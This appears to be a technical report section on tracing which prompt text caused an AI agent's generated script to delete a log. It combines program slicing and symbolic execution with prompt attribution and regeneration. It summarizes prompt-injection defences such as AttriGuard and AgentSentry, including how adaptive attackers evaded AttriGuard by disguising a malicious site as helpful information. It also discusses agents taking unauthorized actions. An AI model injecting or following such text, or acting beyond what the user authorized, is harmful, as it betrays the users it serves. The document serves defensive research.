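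The model, codeparrot-small, relied far more often on general structure and expressions than on loops or conditionals. Khati and colleagues interpret this as a preference for surface syntax over program logic. But they count how often each category appears among the selected tokens, and loops may rank low because programs contain few of them. They also report that sorting tokens into categories cut the randomness of the explanations, measured as entropy, by about half, and they treat this as a sign of real structure. Sorting tokens into categories can never increase entropy, so the drop alone is weak evidence of structure.

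The study measured something closer to prompt attribution with a second model, BART-large, which wrote tests for Java methods. The method under test had an average influence of 0.5 on each generated token, compared with 0.22 for the signatures of other methods and 0.14 for the class name. Averages like these indicate to an investigator which parts of a prompt usually matter. A line that departs from the pattern may deserve a closer look, but the averages can't establish what happened in one script.

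The study also asked 37 people with programming experience to pick out the tokens they thought had produced a piece of code. For code completion, their choices hardly overlapped with the method's, with an average similarity of 0.074 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. For test generation, the average was 0.306. The comparison doesn't show whether the people or the method was right, but it is a reason not to judge an attribution by how plausible it looks. The runbook is the obvious source of line 5 to anyone who reads the prompt, but the model may not have used it to generate that line.

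## Joining program analysis to prompt attribution, and testing the result

To show that the runbook (P2) caused the deletion, an investigator has to connect the runbook to line 5 and line 5 to the deletion. Those two links aren't enough, because a span can influence a line, and the line can influence an effect, without the span changing the effect.

### The procedure in order

The methods fit together in five steps, and each step reduces what the next one has to examine:

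| Step | Method | Result for the cleanup script |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the effect | Choose one execution of one statement | Line 11 deletes old.log on staging |
| Slice | Dynamic slicing, plus tests that guard skipped branches | Lines 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 11 |
| Find the deciding condition | Symbolic execution | e = staging and a > 7 |
| Attribute the deciding statements | Scores for each prompt span | P2 scores highest on lines 4 and 5 |
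| Test by intervention | New scripts from a changed prompt | Most scripts keep old.log without P2 |

In the third step, the investigator decides which statements in the slice to attribute. All eight lines contributed to the deletion, and a different directory in line 3 or a different limit in line 5 would have saved the log. But the complaint is that the script deleted a log younger than 30 days, so the useful comparison is with a script that respects the 30-day limit. Under the recorded settings, lines 4 and 5 account for the difference between the two scripts, so they are the statements to attribute.

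Mistakes in the program analysis carry forward into the prompt attribution. If the slice lacks line 4, nobody will ask where line 4 came from. The investigator should therefore replay the slice and the solver's answer before turning to the prompt. Code written to resist analysis, for example by hiding its commands in encoded text, weakens the results of every step.

### The closest existing systems

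No published system appears to carry out all five steps on code that an agent has written. Several do part of the job.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents Origin, which works back from a security incident to the function call that first brought in malicious content. In the paper's main example, GPT-Researcher, an application that writes research summaries, uses a poisoned file from its knowledge base. The application's log points to the knowledge base but doesn't record function calls. The source code contains 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside text, and clues from the log rule out only 377 of them.

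Origin sorts the program's variables into regions by the kind of information source they handle. An analyst can then search only the code that reads the application's internal sources. In all eight incidents, across five applications, this search led to a single call, which was the correct one. However, Origin analyses code that developers wrote in advance. Cai and colleagues exclude agents whose model decides the next step at run time, and these agents are the most likely to write their own scripts.

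Other tools cover different parts of the problem. AgentArmor, by Wang and colleagues, joins data and control dependences across a whole run but treats a script as one argument. Cui describes TaintP2X, which traces model-generated values to sensitive operations in the surrounding application. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers CaMeL and the LLMbda calculus, which follow values through generated code while it runs and enforce rules about data. Neither links a line of the script to a passage in the prompt. TokenScope, by Esmaeili, groups token scores by statement but doesn't determine what the statement does to files or mail.

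An investigator therefore has to join the results by hand, and the obvious way of doing so gives wrong answers.

### Why influence does not chain

Suppose an attribution method produces these scores, which are invented and add up to 1 on each line:

| Line | P1, request | P2, runbook | P3, style guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the directory | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5, the seven-day limit | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
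| 6, the cutoff | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 12, the mail | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **2.10** | **1.05** | **0.85** |
| **Total without line 12** | **1.20** | **1.05** | **0.75** |

The user's request has the highest total score across all four lines, with a lead of 1.05. Much of that lead comes from line 12, which only sends the mail and is outside the slice for the deletion. Dropping that line cuts the lead to 0.15, so slicing helps, but the order stays the same. The runbook still ranks second, although it supplied the limit that led to the log's deletion. The style guide still has a score of 0.75, although it had no effect on the deletion.

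Most of the style guide's score comes from line 6, where it led the model to choose the name "cutoff". Weighting each line by its importance to the deletion doesn't fix this, because the script can't delete anything without line 6. Line 6 would get the full weight, and the style guide would still score 0.60.

The style guide influenced the name of the variable on the line, but the deletion depends on the variable's value, so the two links don't show that the style guide influenced the deletion.

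A better score would ignore differences in wording that leave the behaviour alone. Let B be the set of all lines that would do the same thing as the original in its place. The score of span s is then

$$\mathrm{score}_B(s) = \log \sum_{\ell \in B} p(\ell \mid C) \;-\; \log \sum_{\ell \in B} p(\ell \mid C \setminus s)$$

For line 6, B contains versions with every possible variable name (with matching changes at line 9), so the style guide's score should fall to about zero. We can't list all of B, but we can sample scripts and see what they do.

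Scoring individual lines can also miss a prompt's influence on what the model leaves out. The cleanup script has no check against a dangerously short limit on production. If a fourth prompt span had told the model to keep scripts under fifteen lines, that instruction might be why the check is missing. Line-by-line attribution would never find this influence, because a missing check has no tokens to score.

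The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes a similar gap in the literature. Methods such as ContextCite and NeuroTaint establish where information came from and what the model's output depended on, but do not test whether that dependence changed the outcome.

### Regenerating the script

The stronger test removes or changes a span, has the model write the script again several times, and compares what the scripts do. If R(C) is the share of scripts written from prompt C that produce the effect, the span's influence on the effect is

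$$\Delta(s) = R(C) - R(C \setminus s)$$

Suppose the model writes 20 scripts from the full prompt and 20 from the prompt without the runbook, and the investigator runs each one in a fresh copy of the replay environment. With the runbook, 18 scripts delete old.log. Without it, 3 do. The difference is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, and an approximate 95% interval is

$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{20} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{20}} \approx 0.55 \text{ to } 0.95$$

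This formula is rough for such small samples. Wilson's method, which works better for rates near 0 or 1, gives an interval from about 0.46 to 0.87. Either way, the runbook made a large difference. The same test on the style guide would probably change the text of most scripts but hardly change the number of deletions.

A single test directory can't show why each script deleted the log. Symbolic execution can, by giving a path condition for each script. The 40 invented scripts might divide like this:

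| Condition for deleting a log | With P2 | Without P2 | old.log |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > 7 on staging, a > d elsewhere | 15 | 0 | deleted |
| a > 7 on every server | 3 | 3 | deleted |
| a > d on every server | 2 | 17 | kept |

The staging rule appears only when the runbook is in the prompt. Three scripts in each group apply a seven-day limit everywhere, which seems to be the model's default rather than an effect of the runbook.

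Comparing the text of programs would be a poor substitute for comparing their behavior. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) gives an example in which models had to count passengers over 60 from coded strings that included a phone number and an age. Three functions from one model used different loops and variable names but always returned the same count. Three from a weaker model looked almost identical, but each took the age from a different part of the phone number.

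Sharma and David group scripts by running them symbolically and comparing the path conditions and resulting values. They search to a fixed depth, so scripts that differ only beyond that depth can end up in the same group. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses a simpler method that runs every script on the same inputs and groups those with identical outcomes, including the type of any error.

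A script that crashes at line 1 also leaves old.log in place. If removing the runbook caused more crashes, the crashes alone would lower the deletion rate, so the investigator should count them separately. *Code-MUE* (2026) likewise doesn't count two scripts as agreeing when both exceed the time limit, since one may be stuck in a loop and the other merely slow.

### Choosing the change and restoring the run

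Removing the runbook also shortens the prompt, which could itself alter the script. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe four kinds of change to an agent's history. For the runbook, they would be:

- Correct the text, so that staging keeps logs for 30 days.
- Keep the words but present them as coming from another source, such as the user.
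- Replace the page with an equally long one that has no bearing on the task.
- Add the seven-day rule to a prompt that didn't contain it.

The correction is probably the most informative here because it should have a specific result. If the runbook supplied the limit, the new scripts should use 30 days on staging and keep the log. Changing the source can have a surprisingly large effect. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to openly correct a wrong claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory rather than from their own earlier reasoning.

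They argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on its history should have evidence from such a rerun, starting from a restored state whose accuracy has been measured. Their experiment shows why the measurement matters. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference.

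So agreement between replays doesn't prove that any of them matches the original run. But the experiment involved no language model, and the final score was the same in every case, so it is unclear how often such errors would change what an agent does.

The starting point also determines what the test measures. Deleting P2 from the final prompt shows how having that text in the prompt affected the script the model wrote. If the runbook had never existed, the agent might have searched further and found another page with the same rule. To include that possibility, the investigator has to restart the agent from a point before the search.

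### Noise and cost

Models hosted by a provider can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, so one regenerated script is weak evidence. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that the number of requests a shared server processes together can change the order of its arithmetic, and the resulting small rounding differences can change a token.

Small effects take more scripts to detect than large ones. If the runbook raised the deletion rate only from 0.8 to 0.9, an investigator would need roughly 100 scripts from each prompt before the interval excluded zero.

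The number of scripts needed also grows with the number of spans. At 20 scripts per prompt, including the unchanged prompt, testing three spans takes 80 scripts and testing 50 retrieved documents takes 1,020. Across 50 tests, two or three irrelevant documents would probably appear to matter at the 95% level by chance. Slicing and attribution help by picking out one or two spans worth testing. Regeneration doesn't need the model's weights or probabilities, so it works through a commercial API if the provider still offers the same version of the model.

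Shah's tool, also called Causal Agent Replay, applies the idea to the steps of an agent's run. It resamples the agent's decision at one step, lets the agent continue from there, and repeats this to see how often the bad outcome returns. Resampling an early step also resamples everything after it, so a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore chooses the latest step where resampling still has a clear effect.

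Resampling the step that wrote the cleanup agent's script would hardly help, because 18 of 20 new scripts also delete the log. The runbook was already in the prompt by then, so it is more useful to examine the earlier step that retrieved it.

### Spans that act together

Removing one span at a time can give a false picture when two spans interact. Suppose the agent had also read a comment in retention.json about staging. In one version of the example, the comment repeats the seven-day rule, so either text is enough. In the other, the runbook gives a rule for "short-lived servers" and the comment says that staging is one, so the model needs both. The deletion rates might be:

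| Spans in the prompt | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Runbook only | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Comment only | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If either text alone is enough, removing one at a time doesn't reveal the effect of either, as with any duplicated text. If both are necessary, removing either one lowers the rate by 0.75, so the two measured effects add up to twice the true total.

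Shah divides the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory. For two spans, the value of span 1 is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the other:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

Here v is the deletion rate when the prompt contains the listed spans. In an artificial test where a failure required two steps to go wrong, Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third. The tool hasn't had a comparable test on real agents, and Shah excludes tools with real side effects.

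Shapley values add up to the total effect, but they don't show how the spans combine to produce it. In the table above, both spans get 0.375 in both versions, although the remedies differ. If either span is enough on its own, the company has to correct both, but if both are necessary, correcting one will do. With only two spans, reporting the rates for all four combinations is better.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fourfold comparison of this kind to stop prompt injection. Each time a tool returns text, the system restores the agent's state and reruns its next decision under four conditions that vary the user's input and the tool's text separately. These reruns cannot affect anything outside the system. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, agents completed 76% of tasks under attack, and the system raised false alarms on 2% to 5% of harmless cases.

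### This script or the model's habits

Regeneration measures what the model tends to write from a prompt, while an investigator usually wants to explain one script. The two deletion rates limit how likely it is that the runbook caused the deletion in a given script. About 90 of every 100 scripts written with the runbook delete old.log, compared with 15 of every 100 written without it. So at most 15 of those 90 would have deleted the log anyway, and at least 75 of the 90, or 83%, did so only because of the runbook. At most 85 of the 90, or 94%, did so only because of the runbook, since only 85 scripts in 100 keep the log without it. These limits treat both rates as exact, which samples of 20 don't justify.

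The path conditions narrow the attribution further. The actual script contains the staging rule, which appeared in 15 of 20 scripts written with the runbook and in none of the 20 written without it. Zero in 20 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% without the runbook, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the rule came from the runbook.

The two kinds of explanation can also disagree. Suppose the model writes a seven-day limit for staging in 18 of 20 scripts whether or not it sees the runbook. Attribution might correctly find that it took the figure from the runbook this time. But correcting or removing the runbook page might not prevent any logs from being deleted, because the model would often write the same limit anyway. Someone deciding what to repair needs the regeneration result, and someone reconstructing what happened needs the attribution as well.

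A compromise is to keep the first three lines of the original script and regenerate only from line 4. This stays closer to that script but leaves out any influence the runbook had on the opening lines. Another idea is to use the same random draws with and without the span. Shah considers this hard for language models because the draws no longer correspond once the contexts diverge.

Conclusions about agents' habits also need a baseline. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 successful attacks in ActBench, a collection of agent safety tests, and found that 84.9% had arrived through the responses of online services. But 84.6% of the tests they could classify put the attack there, so the first figure is little evidence of a particular weakness in how agents treat services. Similarly, a company that finds runbooks behind most unwanted deletions should first check how often its agents read runbooks.

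### AttriGuard and reruns of single tool calls

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, turn the rerun into a defence that works while the agent is running. It tests each tool call before the agent makes it, and it doesn't analyse code:

1. The agent proposes a call in the normal way.
2. Another model rewrites the tool outputs in the agent's history so that they keep their facts but lose their force as instructions. "You should send the report", for instance, becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent.
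3. The agent's model receives the rewritten history, with its own past actions unchanged, and proposes its next calls again.
4. If a matching call appears, the original one goes ahead. Otherwise, AttriGuard blocks it.

The past actions stay fixed because two unconstrained runs would soon diverge for harmless reasons. A call matches if it has the same function name and arguments. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task.

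The ideal quantity behind this test resembles the leave-one-out score:

$$\mathrm{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

Ideally, AttriGuard would compare the probability of a tool call under the real history with its probability under a history in which tool outputs give information but no instructions. These probabilities aren't available from commercial models, so AttriGuard only checks whether the call reappears under the second history.

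He and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with four models and four fixed styles of attack. The table shows two of the models, with times measured under one of the attacks:

| | No defence | CaMeL | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | | | |
| Attacks that succeeded | 16.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without attacks | 57.6% | 38.0% | 67.4% |
| Seconds per task | 11 | 165 | 32 |
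| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | | |
| Attacks that succeeded | 15.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without attacks | 59.8% | 37.0% | 54.4% |
| Seconds per task | 14 | 105 | 41 |

Llama lost about 20 percentage points on travel tasks, where long sequences of calls gave the two versions more chances to differ. When attackers knew the defence and could refine their text over 200 attempts, they succeeded in 7% of 61 cases on Gemini and 10% on Llama, compared with 25% to 82% against the other defences tested. All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attackers presented the site as a source of further information, so visiting it looked like part of the user's task.

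Agents that act through code are a harder case. The function name always matches, because it is always something like "run Python", and two scripts written separately are seldom identical. The judge model would therefore have to decide almost every case. He and colleagues also expect difficulty in settings that contain only code, because facts and instructions there take the same form and are hard to separate by rewriting. Running both scripts in a sandbox and comparing their effects would be more reliable than the judge model's verdict, but slower.

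AttriGuard would probably have let the cleanup script delete old.log, because it looks for text that gives the agent orders and the runbook contained only information. The sentence "staging keeps logs for seven days" is already a plain statement of fact, so the rewriting would not change it, and the model would write the same rule again.

### Influence, permission and blame

Legitimate work often depends on outside information. If a user tells an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number, the agent has to look it up, and the tool's answer then influences the payment. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied how defences based on influence handle such cases.

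They built 24 pairs of cases in which the agent takes the same authorized action with the same values, but one required value comes from the user in one case and from a legitimate tool in the other. To score each case, they removed the user's request and the outside text in turn, estimated how much each had supported the action, and compared the two estimates. With both scoring models, the action looked more like an attack in all 24 pairs when the value came from the tool.

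Unauthorized actions, such as paying someone other than Alice, scored worse on average than authorized ones, so the score contained information about attacks. But the harmless move changed the score more on average than the change to an unauthorized action did. With the threshold set to allow no false alarms, the score caught only 25% of unauthorized actions with one scoring model and 37.5% with the other.

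Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard on matched cases, 240 times for each type of action:

| | Authorized | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Passed because the rerun matched exactly | 70 | 138 |
| Went to the judge model | 169 | 101 |
| Share of judged calls blocked | 66% | 85% |
| Share of all calls blocked | 47.1% | 36.3% |

The judge blocked a larger share of the unauthorized calls it received than of the authorized ones, but it received fewer of them because the rerun had often produced exactly the same call. The overall difference could be due to chance, since the interval runs from 36 points fewer blocks on unauthorized calls to 15 points more. The two actions used the same function and differed only in what the user had allowed, which made these cases much harder than ordinary attacks. They don't contradict AttriGuard's results on AgentDojo, but they show that a low attack rate there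 isn't evidence that the system can tell whether the user allowed an action.

Blocking a call also doesn't determine the final outcome. In live runs with conflicting outside text, AttriGuard reduced the number of runs with the unauthorized outcome from 17 of 70 to 2 of 70. The agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized call, but in none of the 9 where it blocked an authorized one. An investigator tracing a deletion should likewise check whether an earlier block or error led the agent toward the script it wrote.

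For the cleanup script, the tests can show that the runbook influenced the deletion. Whether the script had permission to delete a ten-day-old log depends on whether the company lets a runbook override a user's request, not on how strongly the runbook influenced the model. If the company allows this, the deletion was authorized and the user was unaware of the rule. If it doesn't, the script broke the 30-day limit, and a solver can find every other case where it would do so.

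Blame is a separate question because it depends on what people knew and what they were responsible for. The runbook's author may have written a correct rule for human readers and never expected an agent to apply it. The user may have carelessly approved the script, or may never have seen it. Attribution scores don't show how to divide responsibility between the author and the user, even when they add up to 1.

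### How reference answers are made

To judge attribution methods, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,351 agent runs built for this purpose. Each run is a sequence of components, such as a user message or a tool call with its result. The run's label identifies one earlier component as the main cause of a chosen action. For some unsafe actions, the label also lists the steps that spread the attacker's influence or carried out the harmful action.

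Language models helped produce the labels. A program checked that causes came before effects, and another model reviewed whether the labels made sense. The introduction mentions human review, but the description of the procedure includes only the model reviewer and doesn't mention rerunning an agent without the supposed cause. A high score on the benchmark therefore means agreement with a careful reading of the record, and that reading may be wrong about what caused the action.

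Chen and colleagues tested leave-one-out on whole components, along with an incremental method that reveals the run one component at a time and measures how much each addition raises the action's probability. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first:

| Action to explain | Runs | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 37.2% | 62.1% |
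| Unsafe action | 531 | 54.1% | 34.1% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 409 | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| All | 1,349 | 53.7% | 36.9% |

Ordinary task actions are the hardest to attribute under leave-one-out, although Chen and colleagues write that they are consistently the easiest. This is probably because later steps repeat the user's request in other words, so removing the original has little effect on the model. Even the 37.2% overstates how well the method works, because in 117 of those runs the cause came immediately before the action and there were only two components to choose from. Without those runs, leave-one-out was right 12% of the time.

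Both methods did worse when the cause was further from the action. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found the cause in 85% of runs when the cause came immediately before the action, and in 37% when other steps came between them. It was also much better at recovering the steps that carried out a harmful action than the earlier steps that spread the attacker's influence. A retrieved runbook can easily come many steps before the script it influenced, so an investigator should expect the cause to be harder to find.

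The benchmark's smallest unit is a whole component, so it can't test whether a method connects the runbook to line 5. Planted values would give better reference answers for code. A researcher could put an unusual limit, such as eleven days, into one document, keep the generated scripts that use it, and regenerate them without the document to confirm that the limit disappears. Slicing and running the original scripts would show which planted values changed an effect, so the same cases could test the whole procedure.
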